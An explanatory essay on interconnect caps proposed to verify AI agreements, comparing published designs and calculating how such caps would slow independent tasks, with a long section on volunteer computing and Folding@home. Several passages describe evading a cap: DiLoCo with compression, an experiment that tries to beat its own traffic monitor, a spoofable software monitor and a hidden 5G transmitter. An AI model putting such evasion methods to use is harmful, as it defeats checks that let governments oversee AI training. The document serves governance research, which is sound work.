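# Loosely coupled computing under interconnect caps: which workloads would barely notice, and why

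## What an interconnect cap limits and what makes a workload loosely coupled

An interconnect is the set of links that carry data between chips and between machines in a computing cluster. AI data centres contain thousands of accelerators, which are processors such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that perform many arithmetic operations in parallel. The interconnect lets an operator run them as one large machine. An interconnect cap is a rule or device that limits how fast a chip, a machine or a group of machines can exchange data with others. Since 2024 several researchers have proposed such caps, mostly for international agreements on AI, as a way for one side to check that the other is not training a large new model. A cap slows only the links and leaves the chips at full computing speed, so it would make some kinds of work impractical and barely slow others.

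### How fast the links are

Data moves fastest over short distances. A server, or node, usually holds several accelerators, and the links among them are the fastest in the data center. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* lists a speed of up to 1,800 gigabytes per second (GB/s) per GPU for NVLink, the company's own connection, in its Blackwell chips. NVLink once connected only GPUs within a server, but it now connects GPUs across whole racks. According to *SURMA* (2026), a paper on communication in large GPU clusters, the linked group has grown from 8 GPUs to 72, and NVIDIA is aiming for 576.

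Data moving between servers passes through network cards, cables and switches. Cisco describes an eight-GPU server with 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) of network bandwidth for each GPU. SF Compute, a marketplace for GPU time, asks for at least that much with most current NVIDIA chips and twice as much with the B300. A byte is eight bits, so 400 Gb/s is 50 GB/s, about a thirty-sixth of the NVLink figure. Connections over the public internet are hundreds of times slower still. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put a 5G phone at roughly 500 megabits per second, or 62.5 megabytes per second (MB/s).

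Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and takes up about 810 GB at two bytes per parameter. Copying it would take under a second over an NVLink connection, 16 seconds over a 400 Gb/s network link, a little over three and a half hours over the phone connection, and 75 days under the tightest cap anyone has put a number on.

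Engineers use the word "pod" for a group of accelerators that share fast links. The supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood gives the examples of an eight-GPU server, which has a pod size of eight, and a rack of 72 GPUs joined by NVLink, which has a pod size of 72. He adds that some builders, including Meta, use the term differently. In the cap proposals, a pod is a group of chips with fast links to each other and a capped link to everything outside, including other pods, storage and the internet.

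### Why training needs the links and serving a model does not

Ordinary large-scale training runs many copies of the model at once, each on its own group of accelerators and with its own share of the training data. At every step, each group uses its data to compute gradients, which indicate how to adjust each parameter. The groups must average their gradients before any of them can start the next step. Because there is one gradient per parameter, every exchange is about as large as the model.

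Inference, which means serving a finished model to users, involves nothing similar. Each group of accelerators has a copy of the model and answers the questions it receives, regardless of what other groups receive.

Scher and Thiergart calculated the gap for Llama 3.1 405B. For most of its training, Meta spread each copy of the model over 128 GPUs, and one step took about 6.2 seconds. In each step, every group of 128 had to send about 812 GB of gradients and receive as much back, or 131 GB/s in each direction. For inference, they took a published rate of 5,000 tokens per second on 16 GPUs (a token is a word or a piece of one), scaled it up to 128 GPUs and allowed 17 bits per token, enough to number every entry in the model's vocabulary. That comes to 85 KB/s, about 1.5 million times less than training. Training and inference both need fast links inside the group, because a model this large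 has to spread over many chips, so the proposals cap bandwidth only at the pod's boundary.

Someone training in secret, though, would use a distributed method such as DiLoCo, which lets each group of GPUs take many steps between exchanges, and would compress the data exchanged. Scher and Thiergart allowed for a hundredfold saving from the less frequent exchanges and another from compression, which together lower the required bandwidth from 131 GB/s to 13.1 MB/s. They wanted to make even this kind of training about a hundred times slower, so they arrived at a cap of 125 KB/s each way for a pod of 128 GPUs. They call the figure illustrative and say a real limit would need extensive work with AI developers.

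The fit is tight. Inference at 85 KB/s already uses two thirds of the allowance.

### The published designs

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, introduced the basic idea in January 2024 under the name "Fixed Set". Their working paper looked for technical features that could justify exempting advanced chips from American export controls, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Their purpose, as quoted in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), was to prevent "many consumer device-chips from being aggregated into a supercomputer".

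O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how a Fixed Set would work. Each chip would be authorized to connect only to the other chips in its pod, and security hardware would disable the chips if anyone altered their firmware or attached more chips. The pod could still communicate with the outside, but at a severely limited rate. They also sketch a looser variant in which a regulator can raise or lower the number of chips that may connect, or the total bandwidth between them. They don't specify the Fixed Set's external bandwidth, and they list the right pod size, the right limit and how to replace a broken chip as open research questions.

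Scher and Thiergart instead propose retrofitting existing data centres. Special networking equipment would give each pod either a very slow connection or a normal one, and inspectors and cameras would check which setting was in use. They also suggest enclosing pods in Faraday cages, which block radio signals, because a hidden transmitter no faster than a 5G phone would be enough to defeat the cap. The slow setting could not apply all the time, because loading the model over it would take 75 days, so they propose opening the fast connection at intervals, for example once every 48 hours.

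The first of these limits to come with measurements is in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026). Aaron Scher supervised the project, so the people who ran the test were close to the proposal. They used two Microsoft Azure servers, each with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs, joined by a single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link, and wrote a small program to record the traffic every 15 seconds. They then ran jobs that a cap should stop and jobs that it should allow.

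Training across both servers kept the link busy, averaging 2 to 3 GB/s for both an ordinary model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters) and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Another of the paper's plots shows training at about 1 GB/s. Text inference averaged about 10 KB/s, with brief spikes as requests arrived. Among the permitted jobs, image generation came closest to the cap, peaking at around 700 KB/s with one request every two seconds. Video generation put less load on the link than image generation because each clip takes so much computing that the bursts of data are further apart.

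Based on these results, they set a limit of 1 MB/s between nodes, with a separate alarm for more than 2 GB in an hour. They also tried to get past their own monitor with DiLoCo, exchanging data only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange still produced a burst of 150 to 200 MB/s, which set off the alarm. Loading a model onto the GPUs also broke the limit, and this will be a problem for any cap in this range.

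Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their four-GPU experiment was far smaller than a data centre. Their monitor was software running on the operator's own machines, and they call it trivially spoofable in that form. Their text model ran inside a single server, so the link carried little except requests and answers. Large production models spread over many servers, so a limit around each server would restrict traffic between parts of the same model. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, they draw the boundary around a group of 72 GPUs and estimate that inference would still need about 1.4 MB/s, which is more than the limit that worked in the experiment.

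Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* sets a much higher cap. It limits a pod of one NVIDIA rack, with 72 GPUs, to 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over 60 seconds. Lucid develops verification systems of this sort, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. The figure comes from an appendix that Lucid says was generated by Anthropic's model Claude. The appendix bases the cap on the busiest legitimate pod, which would take in 5 to 6 MB/s if it served only text, with a generous allowance for formatting and retries, or 30 to 60 MB/s if it were flooded with images. The cap is at least double the image estimate.

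Lucid can allow the higher cap because its design also relies on limited memory and random routing. Each pod has too little memory to hold a training copy of a model much larger than today's, and a router assigns requests to pods at random, which makes it hard for one pod to pass data to a chosen partner. Lucid would also restrict every pod to answering model requests, which would exclude a film studio's rendering job no matter how little data it moved. Nobody has built the system yet, but the company is working on a proof of concept.

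| Design | Chips with fast links among themselves | Cap on traffic to the outside | Most data per GPU per day at the cap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Set (Kulp and colleagues, 2024) | A predefined pod; O'Gara and colleagues leave the size open | "Severely" limited; no figure in the same account | Not defined | Proposal |
| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | 128 GPUs | 125 KB/s each way | 84 MB each way | Illustrative calculation |
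| Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) | A node of 2 GPUs | 1 MB/s | 43 GB | Software prototype on four GPUs |
| Lucid Computing (2026) | 72 GPUs | 125 MB/s each way | 150 GB each way | Design; proof of concept in development |

All of these are proposals or prototypes. To make them comparable, the fourth column multiplies each cap by the seconds in a day and divides by the number of GPUs behind it. Lucid would let a GPU move nearly 1,800 times as much data in a day as Scher and Thiergart would. The 43 GB in the third row is high largely because the experiment used tiny nodes. On an ordinary eight-GPU server, the same 1 MB/s would leave each GPU about 11 GB.

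The proposed caps differ so much that whether a cap would hurt a given workload depends on which cap is meant. It is also unclear whether the caps will rise or fall over time. Faster chips serve more tokens per second, so a cap would have to rise to leave inference undisturbed, but better distributed training is a reason to lower it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects fixed-set limits to become less valuable, perhaps quickly, as training methods need less bandwidth. A government that wanted to keep such a limit effective would have to tighten it, and other users of the chips would lose whatever slack the looser designs gave them. That slack is accidental, because Scher and Thiergart, Sarbakysh and Moskvin, and Lucid all chose their numbers by comparing training with inference, and other kinds of computing played no part in the choice.

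### Tight and loose coupling

Coupling is how much the parts of a computing job depend on one another. In a tightly coupled workload, the parts must exchange data repeatedly while they run, so a delay in one holds up the others. Ordinary AI training is tightly coupled. So is weather simulation, which divides the atmosphere into blocks and must update each block with fresh values from its neighbours at every step of simulated time.

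A loosely coupled workload consists of tasks that exchange little data, mostly at their start and end. A group of teachers marking an exam works this way. They meet in the morning to agree on the marking scheme, mark scripts alone all day, and pool the marks in the evening. A slow road between their houses would add a few minutes to their travel at either end of the day.

Some problems split into tasks that need no communication with each other. Ten people peeling a sack of potatoes, for example, can each take a share and finish it without knowing how the others are getting on. Programmers call such problems embarrassingly parallel because splitting them takes so little ingenuity. Someone still has to hand out the potatoes and collect them. The equivalent on a computer is staging, which means copying a task's input data to the machine before it runs and copying its results away afterwards.

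Coupling describes traffic between tasks, while a cap applies to all traffic across the edge of a pod, including staging, which moves input and output files. A network device that counts bytes counts a file from the storage system the same way as a gradient from another pod. An embarrassingly parallel job with enormous input files can therefore hit a cap that a job whose tasks communicate more often, but in small messages, would stay under. Conversely, a tightly coupled simulation that fits inside one pod of 72 GPUs keeps all its fast links, and the cap affects only the data it moves in and out of the pod.

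The relevant measure is traffic per accelerator-day, which is the data a workload moves into and out of a pod divided by the days of accelerator time it uses. If this is well below a design's value in the fourth column of the table, the workload has bandwidth to spare under that design, at least on average. The actual delay depends on how the workload's transfer time compares with its computing time.

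### The claim

Inference is loosely coupled between pods. Groups of chips work through separate requests, and only small amounts of text or images pass in and out, which is why a cap can stop training and leave inference alone. Much other computing may also be loosely coupled. Rendering a film means computing thousands of frames that do not depend on each other, and screening a library of molecules for a possible drug means scoring each molecule separately.

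The claim to test is that much legitimate demand needs a lot of computing in total but little bandwidth. If it is right, estimates that treat every capped accelerator as lost to all uses except approved AI services overstate the cost of interconnect caps. For example, a laboratory with a hundred thousand independent tasks could run them on capped pods and get nearly the same work out of each chip, with somewhat longer waits for files.

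This claim could be wrong in several ways. The tasks might carry more data than people assume when they call them "independent". They might make up only a small part of demand, so sparing them would preserve little. Or they might run mostly on ordinary processors that a cap wouldn't cover. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, and they infer that rules aimed at those chips could have minimal effects outside AI. But a count of all chips includes simple ones, such as those in washing machines, so it understates the AI chips' share of the world's computing power. The inference still has some force, but work that escapes the cap because it never used AI chips can't show that capped AI chips would remain useful for other purposes.

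O'Gara and colleagues also leave open how regulators could enforce limits through networking equipment without harming other activities that rely on it. The 2026 experiment by Sarbakysh and Moskvin does not settle this question, because they say they did not test non-AI uses of AI chips. Their example of such a use is weather simulation, which is close to the worst case under a cap when the model is too big for one pod. They also did not test loosely coupled work, such as rendering a batch of film frames or running a drug screen.

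## How to work out what a cap costs an independent task

Sarbakysh and Moskvin left loosely coupled work out of their experiment, so finding out how much a cap would slow it requires a calculation. Calculations are scarce too. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed twenty proposed mechanisms and found no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limits would stop frontier training while permitting legitimate high-performance computing. For an independent task, the calculation needs only the task's computing time, the amount of data it moves and the bandwidth it gets.

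### Three reasons a cap may spare a task

A cap does not affect some tasks because they run on hardware it does not cover. Scher and Thiergart expect an agreement to define certain chips as "AI chips" and leave out the rest, as American export controls already do. They also suggest keeping other computers out of AI data centres so that monitoring does not affect those computers. A drug screen on ordinary processors would then run as before. It is less clear whether consumer graphics cards would be exempt. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a draft American chip security bill that explicitly excludes consumer hardware, but the bill is not about interconnect caps. Kulp and colleagues designed the Fixed Set partly to stop people from building supercomputers out of consumer chips, and a rule with that aim could hardly exclude those chips.

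Other tasks use covered chips but fit inside one pod. Whether a task fits often depends on how much memory it needs. The GPUs in Lucid Computing's 72-GPU rack have a total of 13.5 TB, and 128 H100s with 80 GB each have about 10 TB. The two-GPU servers that Sarbakysh and Moskvin used had 160 GB each. A simulation that needs 1 TB would run at full speed in either of the large pods, however often its parts exchange data, but would have to spread over at least seven of the two-GPU servers.

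The remaining tasks send only a small amount of data across the edge of a pod. What counts as small depends on the cap, and the rest of the arithmetic is about these tasks. The reason a given workload is protected matters, because widening the definition of an AI chip would hurt different users than shrinking the pod or lowering the cap would.

### The slowdown

Suppose a task computes for T seconds, moves D bytes in and out, and gets B bytes per second of bandwidth under the cap. The transfer then takes D/B seconds. On an uncapped data-centre link, the transfer is usually so short that the whole task takes about T seconds, so T is a fair baseline.

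If the machine fetches the input, then computes, then sends the results away, the total is T + D/B. Dividing by T gives:

slowdown = 1 + D/(BT)

A better-organised machine fetches the next task's input while it works on the current one. Over a long series of tasks, either the link or the chip sets the pace, whichever is slower:

slowdown = max(1, D/(BT))

When transfers run alongside the computing and take less time than it does, the cap adds only the wait for the first input and the last result. The machine does need somewhere to keep the next input. Lucid Computing allots each rack 4 TB of fast storage, which is plenty for inputs of a few gigabytes per GPU.

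Overlapping transfer with computing helps little when a task is badly short of bandwidth. It saves at most half the total time, and it saves that much only when the two take equally long. If the transfer takes 100 times as long as the computing, overlapping them saves about one percent.

Two of the published caps apply separately to incoming and outgoing data, so when a machine sends and receives at once, the total transfer time is the longer of the two. Scher and Thiergart would ideally set the two limits separately for each pod, according to its declared work. For example, they would set a very low output limit for pods that generate long texts, because those pods produce data slowly. The same setting would poorly suit a task that reads a small file and writes a large one.

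### An allowance per accelerator-day

The bandwidth B is a task's share of the pod's cap. If every GPU in a pod runs the same kind of task, each gets an equal share on average. Over a day, that share comes to the per-GPU limits compared earlier: 84 MB for Scher and Thiergart, 43 GB for Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two-GPU node, and 150 GB for Lucid. The designers published only the caps, so these daily allowances and the results in the table below are calculated from them.

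The slowdown, D/(BT), is the task's traffic per accelerator-day divided by the allowance. If communication and computation don't overlap, a user who can accept a ten percent slowdown can move a tenth of the allowance, which is about 8 MB, 4 GB or 15 GB per accelerator-day, depending on the cap.

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory has thousands of batches of microscope images to analyse. Each batch is 2 GB, takes one GPU six hours to process, and produces a table of results small enough to ignore. Each GPU processes four batches a day, so the traffic is 8 GB per accelerator-day.

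| Cap | Bandwidth per GPU | Allowance per accelerator-day | Time to fetch 2 GB | Slowdown if transfer and computing alternate | Slowdown if they overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 977 bytes/s | 84 MB | 24 days | 96 | 95 |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 500 KB/s | 43 GB | 67 minutes | 1.19 | 1 |
| Lucid Computing | 1.7 MB/s | 150 GB | 19 minutes | 1.05 | 1 |

Under the tightest cap the work is hopeless. The pod's GPUs could analyse 512 batches a day, but the link would deliver only five. The laboratory would have to load its images while the fast connection was open, or give most of the GPUs to other tasks that move almost nothing. Under the other two caps, a little planning removes the cost altogether. (The last row considers bandwidth alone. Lucid's pods may only answer model requests, so they could not run this task at any speed.)

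The 43 GB figure is too generous if Sarbakysh and Moskvin's second rule also applies. Their alarm for more than 2 GB in an hour allows the node at most 48 GB a day, or 24 GB per GPU. It also catches bursts, so the laboratory would have to spread out its downloads. If both GPUs in a node fetched their images at the start of the six hours, the link would carry 3.6 GB in the first hour and set off the alarm, even though the six-hour average is well under 1 GB an hour.

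All three caps are stricter than an earlier proposal, described by Ansari, to hold communication outside an authorised pod below 1 GB/s. That proposal goes back to a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. If the limit applied to each chip, it would allow 86 TB per accelerator-day, almost 600 times Lucid's allowance.

Some transfers can also wait a long time even when a link's average load is well below its capacity. Prasanna (2026), in *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?*, simulated equal-sized transfers arriving at random on a shared link. With the link half full, the unluckiest one percent waited about three times as long as a transfer takes. At 70 percent full they waited about seven times as long, and at 90 percent more than twenty times. Prasanna works for Lightstorm, a network operator with an interest in selling capacity, but standard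 queueing theory predicts the same effect. The delays matter most for work that arrives unpredictably, such as questions to a chatbot. A laboratory knows days in advance which images it will analyse and can keep a few batches waiting on local storage, so it can run its link much closer to full.

### Jobs that pay at every step

The same formula covers a tightly coupled job, with T as the computing time of a single step and D as the data exchanged in it. The slowdown is large because T is so short. Lucid Computing works through a training run for a model of 60 trillion parameters spread over 36 racks. At each step, every rack computes for about 9.3 seconds and then moves about 3.3 TB of gradients. At 125 MB/s the transfer takes 26,700 seconds, so each step takes roughly 2,900 times as long as the computing alone. If the same rack had to move 3.3 TB only once per day of computing, the transfer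 would add 31 percent to the running time.

Training jobs vary in how much bandwidth they need. Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, recorded the communication of real AI jobs and modelled how they would run on slower networks. With links of 20 Gb/s, a training step for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 128 GPUs took nearly 30 times as long as at its normal bandwidth. Bandwidth hardly affected the training of xAI's Grok-1 on 4,096 GPUs, because computing took up most of the time. But the slowest links they modelled ran at 10 Gb/s, ten times what Lucid would allow a whole rack, so the Grok result isn't evidence that such a job would tolerate a cap that low.

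Bandwidth is only part of what a message costs. Bonato and colleagues use a standard model in which a message of m bytes takes this long to arrive:

message time = L + (m − 1)G + 2o

L is the latency, the delay before the first byte gets across the network. G is the time each further byte takes, or the inverse of the bandwidth. The fixed time the processor at each end spends on a message is o. A cap raises G but need not change L, although a busy link adds waiting time.

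Latency is a few hundred nanoseconds inside a server, a few microseconds between servers in a good cluster, and more than half a millisecond between distant data centres. Bonato and colleagues modelled the effect on Grok training of raising the latency between servers from 4 microseconds to 1 millisecond. The running time changed by less than 0.3 percent on 16 GPUs, but rose from about 11 seconds to 31 on 4,096. The 4,096-GPU job has a chain of roughly 22,500 messages, each of which has to wait for the one before, so an extra millisecond per message adds about 20 seconds.

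An independent task has no such chain. It fetches its input in a few large transfers, so even a one-second delay is negligible over six hours of computing. The exception is input made up of many small files. A program that requests a million files one after another, each with a 1-millisecond delay, spends 17 minutes waiting regardless of bandwidth. Packing the files into a single archive first avoids most of that wait.

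### Independent tasks can still need bandwidth

Independent tasks still have to fetch inputs and return results. *Distributed Computing Economics* (Gray, 2003) gives two examples that distinguish this traffic from communication between tasks.

One is a simulation of a crack spreading through a solid. It reads about 100 MB, writes about 10 GB and uses more than seven years of processor time, so its input and output are very small for the computing it does. But its parts exchange so much data while it runs that it needs a tightly connected cluster. If it fitted inside one pod, sending out the 10 GB would take 80 seconds at Lucid's limit and 22 hours at Scher and Thiergart's.

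The other example is the search for matches to a DNA sequence. The searches are independent, but each needs a database that was already 40 to 50 GB at the time. Copying 40 GB into a pod takes about five minutes at 125 MB/s, 11 hours at 1 MB/s and almost four days at 125 KB/s. Most searches needed only a few minutes of processor time, so Gray thought sending the database out for each one made no sense, and recommended permanent servers that keep a copy.

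That advice also applies to capped pods. If ten thousand searches use the database once it is inside the pod, each search's share of the transfer is only 4 MB. So D in the formula should be a task's own data plus its share of the data the tasks have in common.

Sharing doesn't help when every task has its own large input. Kola, Kosar and colleagues describe astronomers who looked for bright galaxies by running the same program 2,611 times, each time on a different 1.1 GB image. The runs were independent, so the problem is embarrassingly parallel, but the images total 2.9 TB. Loading them all into one pod would take a little over six hours at Lucid's limit, 33 days at Sarbakysh and Moskvin's, and about nine months at Scher and Thiergart's. Using more pods would shorten this in proportion.

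Gray asked when it pays to send a task to a distant computer. His answer has the same form as the slowdown formula, with money in place of time. At 2003 prices, sending a megabyte over the internet cost about as much as a minute of computing, so a task that computed for less than a minute per megabyte was cheaper to run locally. That puts his break-even point at about 1.4 GB per processor-day, which falls between the two tighter caps. Processors in 2003 were far slower than today's GPUs, so a task that passed his test then might not pass the equivalent test now.

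He also recommended doing as much of the work as possible where the data already is. Ordinary processors outside a capped pod could, for example, cut blank areas out of the astronomers' images so that the link carries only the parts worth analysing.

Recomputing data instead of sending it also saves bandwidth. Prasanna compares the two for the working notes that a language model keeps on a conversation. For a 70-billion-parameter model, sending the notes to another site is faster than recomputing them only on links above roughly 9 to 111 Gb/s, depending on the model's design and how efficiently the GPUs run. Even Lucid's cap is far below that, so a capped pod should generally recompute such notes. It should do the same with any other intermediate data it can regenerate in less time than D/B. Raw observations, such as photographs of the sky, can't be recomputed, so they have to be sent.

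### Faster chips

A faster chip shortens T but doesn't change D, so D/(BT) rises. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing hardware, NVIDIA's A100 from 2020 can do about 310 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and the B300 from 2025 about 2,500 trillion. If the microscope task takes its six hours on an A100 and speeds up in proportion, it takes 45 minutes on a B300, but fetching the images under the cap of 1 MB/s for two GPUs still takes 67 minutes.

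The slowdown without overlap rises from 1.19 to about 2.5. With overlap, it rises from 1, meaning no slowdown, to almost 1.5, because the chip now finishes each batch before the next one arrives. The laboratory still gets its results sooner than before. Without overlap, its total time per batch falls from just over seven hours to just under two, which is less than a fourfold gain from a chip that is eight times as fast. With overlap, a chip any faster than that would bring no further gain.

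Epoch AI estimates that 16-bit performance across many kinds of AI hardware grows by 36 percent a year. At that rate, with the caps held fixed, the microscope task's transfer time would equal its computing time in about five and a half years under Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap, and in nine or ten under Lucid's.

The bandwidth available for each operation shrinks even without a cap, but more slowly. Prasanna estimates that the computing power of leading GPUs grows by about 48 percent a year and network capacity by 25 to 32 percent, so bandwidth per operation shrinks by 11 to 16 percent a year. If a cap held bandwidth constant while chips improved at that pace, it would shrink by 32 percent a year. Bonato and colleagues kept computing speed fixed in their model and warn that faster chips could expose more of the time spent on communication.

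How much this affects a particular task depends on the arithmetic it does. Much scientific software uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers instead of the shorter ones that suit AI. In Epoch AI's figures for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H100 is about three and a half times as fast as the A100, but the later B200 is slightly slower than the H100. The cap would therefore slow a task limited by that kind of arithmetic no more on the B200 than on the H100. People also tend to give faster machines more work. If the laboratory uses its new chips to analyse each image more thoroughly, so that a batch still takes six hours, the cap will slow the work no more than it did before.

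## Volunteer computing: large projects that run over home internet connections

Volunteer computing uses privately owned computers and phones for scientific research. The owner installs a program that fetches pieces of work from a project, runs them when the machine has spare capacity and sends back the results. The machines are connected only by ordinary internet connections, so work that needs a fast interconnect has never been practical on them. This makes volunteer computing the nearest thing to a natural experiment on interconnect caps, because for more than 25 years scientists have had a large supply of nearly free processors with slow links and have had to find work that suits them.

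Most projects use BOINC, open-source software from the University of California, Berkeley. Anderson, who led BOINC's development, counted about 30 projects and 700,000 active devices, with 560,000 GPUs among them (*BOINC*, 2019). Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, uses its own software but works in much the same way.

### From download to accepted result

A work unit is one piece of a project's work together with the files it needs. The volunteer's machine always makes the first contact. It describes its hardware to the project's server and asks for work, and the server picks a unit that the machine can probably finish before the deadline. The machine then downloads the input files, plus the scientific program if it lacks the current version. According to *SETI@home* (2025), an account of the project that searched radio recordings for signs of alien technology, volunteers had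 to install new software themselves whenever the analysis changed, until the project moved to BOINC in 2005.

The machine needs nothing from the server while it computes. Every few minutes BOINC has the program write a checkpoint, a file that records its progress, so an owner who switches the computer off loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. When the computation finishes, the machine uploads its output and requests more work.

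Returned results may be wrong because hardware fails and some volunteers cheat, so many projects send each unit to two unrelated computers and accept the answer if both agree. If they disagree, the server sends out a third copy. Checking every result this way would halve the project's capacity, so BOINC records each machine's reliability and checks results from reliable machines only occasionally. If a result hasn't arrived by its deadline, which may be a few weeks away, the server sends the unit out again.

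A data centre could drop most of these precautions, since the operator knows the machines and they stay in place. Double-checking doesn't change traffic per accelerator-day, because it doubles the computing along with the data. Short units raise it, because every unit brings its own downloads. Anderson recommends about an hour per unit, partly to keep volunteers interested. On a capped pod, the same work could run in day-long units and fetch its starting files once instead of 24 times. BOINC can also leave a large input file on a volunteer's machine and send it more units that use that file, much as Gray recommended keeping a permanent copy of the DNA database next to the processors.

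### Splitting up a protein simulation

Simulating a protein doesn't divide naturally into pieces the way searching radio recordings does. A molecular dynamics program calculates the forces among all the atoms in the protein and the surrounding water, moves every atom slightly, and repeats. In *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) used steps of 4 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so one microsecond of protein movement took 250 million steps.

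A modern GPU might simulate 500 nanoseconds of a modest-sized protein's movement per day, taking about 0.7 milliseconds to compute each time step. Splitting the atoms between GPUs in two homes would add a delay of perhaps 20 milliseconds to every step, making the simulation about thirty times slower. Keeping everything on one GPU avoids the delay, but many proteins take around a millisecond to fold, and simulating a millisecond at that speed would take five and a half years.

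Folding@home began in 2000 with a way around this, which Voelz, Pande and Bowman (2023), in *Folding@home*, describe. They have all worked on the project, and Pande founded it. The simplest proteins wander among unfolded shapes until a chance movement carries them over an energy barrier into the folded shape. A thousand short simulations have about as many chances to catch that movement as one simulation a thousand times as long. If a protein folds at an average rate k, then among M independent runs the first folding comes, on average, after

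time to first folding = 1/(Mk)

This works when there is a single barrier. If there are two, a run has to get over both by itself, and the other runs can't help it. The general formula is

time to first folding = ∫ [1 − F(t)]^M dt, from t = 0 to infinity

where F(t) is the chance that a single run has folded by time t. For two barriers that are equally hard to cross, the formula gives a speedup of only about 15 from a hundred runs. Even small proteins turned out to pause in intermediate shapes for longer than a single run lasted, so the project needed a way to join runs that each covered part of the journey.

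A Markov state model combines the results of many short runs. Researchers sort the snapshots from all the runs into groups of similar shapes, called states. For each pair of states, they then count how often a run in the first was in the second a fixed time later, called the lag time. These counts give a table of probabilities that connects a run that goes from unfolded to half-folded with another that goes from half-folded to folded, even if no run covered both steps. For example, if the chance of folding within a lag time of 10 nanoseconds is one in 100,000, the average folding time is a millisecond, although each run may have lasted only 100 nanoseconds.

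Voelz and colleagues simulated the folding of NTL9, a protein fragment of 39 amino acids. They sorted its shapes into 100,000 small states and merged those into 2,000 larger ones. Only a few runs folded from start to finish, but in the model built from these states, the slowest process took about a millisecond, close to the folding time in experiments.

Adaptive sampling makes the short runs more useful by choosing where they start. In the FAST method that Zimmerman and colleagues used, researchers run a batch of simulations, build a Markov state model, and rank its states by how much a new run from each would probably reveal. The next batch starts from the highest-ranked states. A study of a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, *Apolipoprotein E4 has extensive conformational heterogeneity in lipid-free and lipid-bound forms*, began with 20 such rounds, which produced 18,182 starting shapes.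 Folding@home then launched five runs from each. The runs averaged about 38 nanoseconds and none exceeded 100, but together they covered 3.45 milliseconds.

Adaptive sampling adds a little coupling, because each round has to wait for the one before. For the coronavirus's spike protein, Zimmerman and colleagues ran the rounds on Microsoft's Azure cloud, 22 simulations at a time, and used volunteers for the much longer runs that followed. They don't explain the choice, but the rounds would have been slow on volunteers' computers, which aren't always on. Little data passes between rounds, so a capped pod, whose machines stay on, should handle the rounds better than volunteers could.

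### What short runs lose

Specialists still disagree about how far to trust a model pieced together from short runs. In *LiveCoMS Roundtable*, Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues (2026) collect eleven views, several from people who work with Folding@home data.

One source of error is that a protein's next move can depend on its earlier states, while the model assumes it depends only on the present one. Each state contains many slightly different shapes, and which of them the protein has depends on where it came from. A longer lag time weakens this dependence but skips over quick events. Daniel Zuckerman argues that the error would remain even with unlimited data, though he also describes a method with a second table of probabilities that avoids it for several important quantities.

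The choice of starting shapes causes another problem. A long enough simulation visits each shape about as often as a real protein does, while short runs mostly visit shapes close to their starting ones. Amedeo Caflisch and a colleague tested how much this matters on a variant of a small protein called protein G. They could check short distributed runs against one very long simulation, which most projects lack. A standard model of all the short runs had larger errors in folding times and energies than a model that left out the poorly sampled shapes.

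Short runs are also a poor way to measure a protein's stability. Vincent Voelz gives the example of a protein that folds within a microsecond and is unfolded only about 0.02 percent of the time. Researchers starting from the folded shape would need an average of 5 milliseconds of simulation to see it unfold once, and far more to measure the rate well. Voelz also keeps finding the opposite problem in large datasets, where a protein happens to unfold in a single stray run and the software wrongly identifies that as the protein's most important motion.

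Slow links don't explain all of this. *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* (2026), a review, finds that researchers can directly observe folding only in small, fast-folding proteins, even on specialised hardware. A capped pod would also lose less than a network of home computers, because its GPUs keep running and have fast links to each other. Many simulations no longer need even those links. According to *Structural biology in the age of X-ray free-electron lasers and exascale computing*, a single workstation GPU can now match the speed at which 256 supercomputer nodes simulated a whole small virus in 2006.

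### The surge of 2020

When Folding@home turned to the coronavirus in early 2020, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months. Zimmerman and colleagues put its peak at 1.01 exaFLOPS (about a billion billion arithmetic operations per second), five times the peak of Summit, then the fastest conventional supercomputer.

That speed is an estimate, because machines contact the servers only at the start and end of a work unit, which can be tens of minutes to a few days apart. The researchers counted the devices that took part within a three-day window, about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores, and multiplied by an assumed speed for each. They chose low speeds, below those of a graphics card from 2014. On the other hand, the machines were not necessarily all running at once, and for each GPU the researchers counted the operations an ordinary processor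 would need for the same work, roughly double what the GPU itself performs. Counting the GPUs' own operations gives about 0.5 exaFLOPS. Folding@home's *Project Timeline* gives a higher figure, about 1.5 exaFLOPS on 25 March 2020, probably because the project's website counts devices over a longer window.

The simulations covered a tenth of a second of protein movement in total, whereas a typical dataset for one protein covers a few microseconds. They showed the spike, which the virus uses to attach to human cells, opening much wider than experiments had captured. This explained how antibodies could reach parts of the spike that looked buried. Imaging experiments later confirmed the wide opening, according to the Folding@home timeline. The simulations also revealed more than 50 "cryptic" pockets, cavities that don't appear in the usual experimental structures and might fit a drug.

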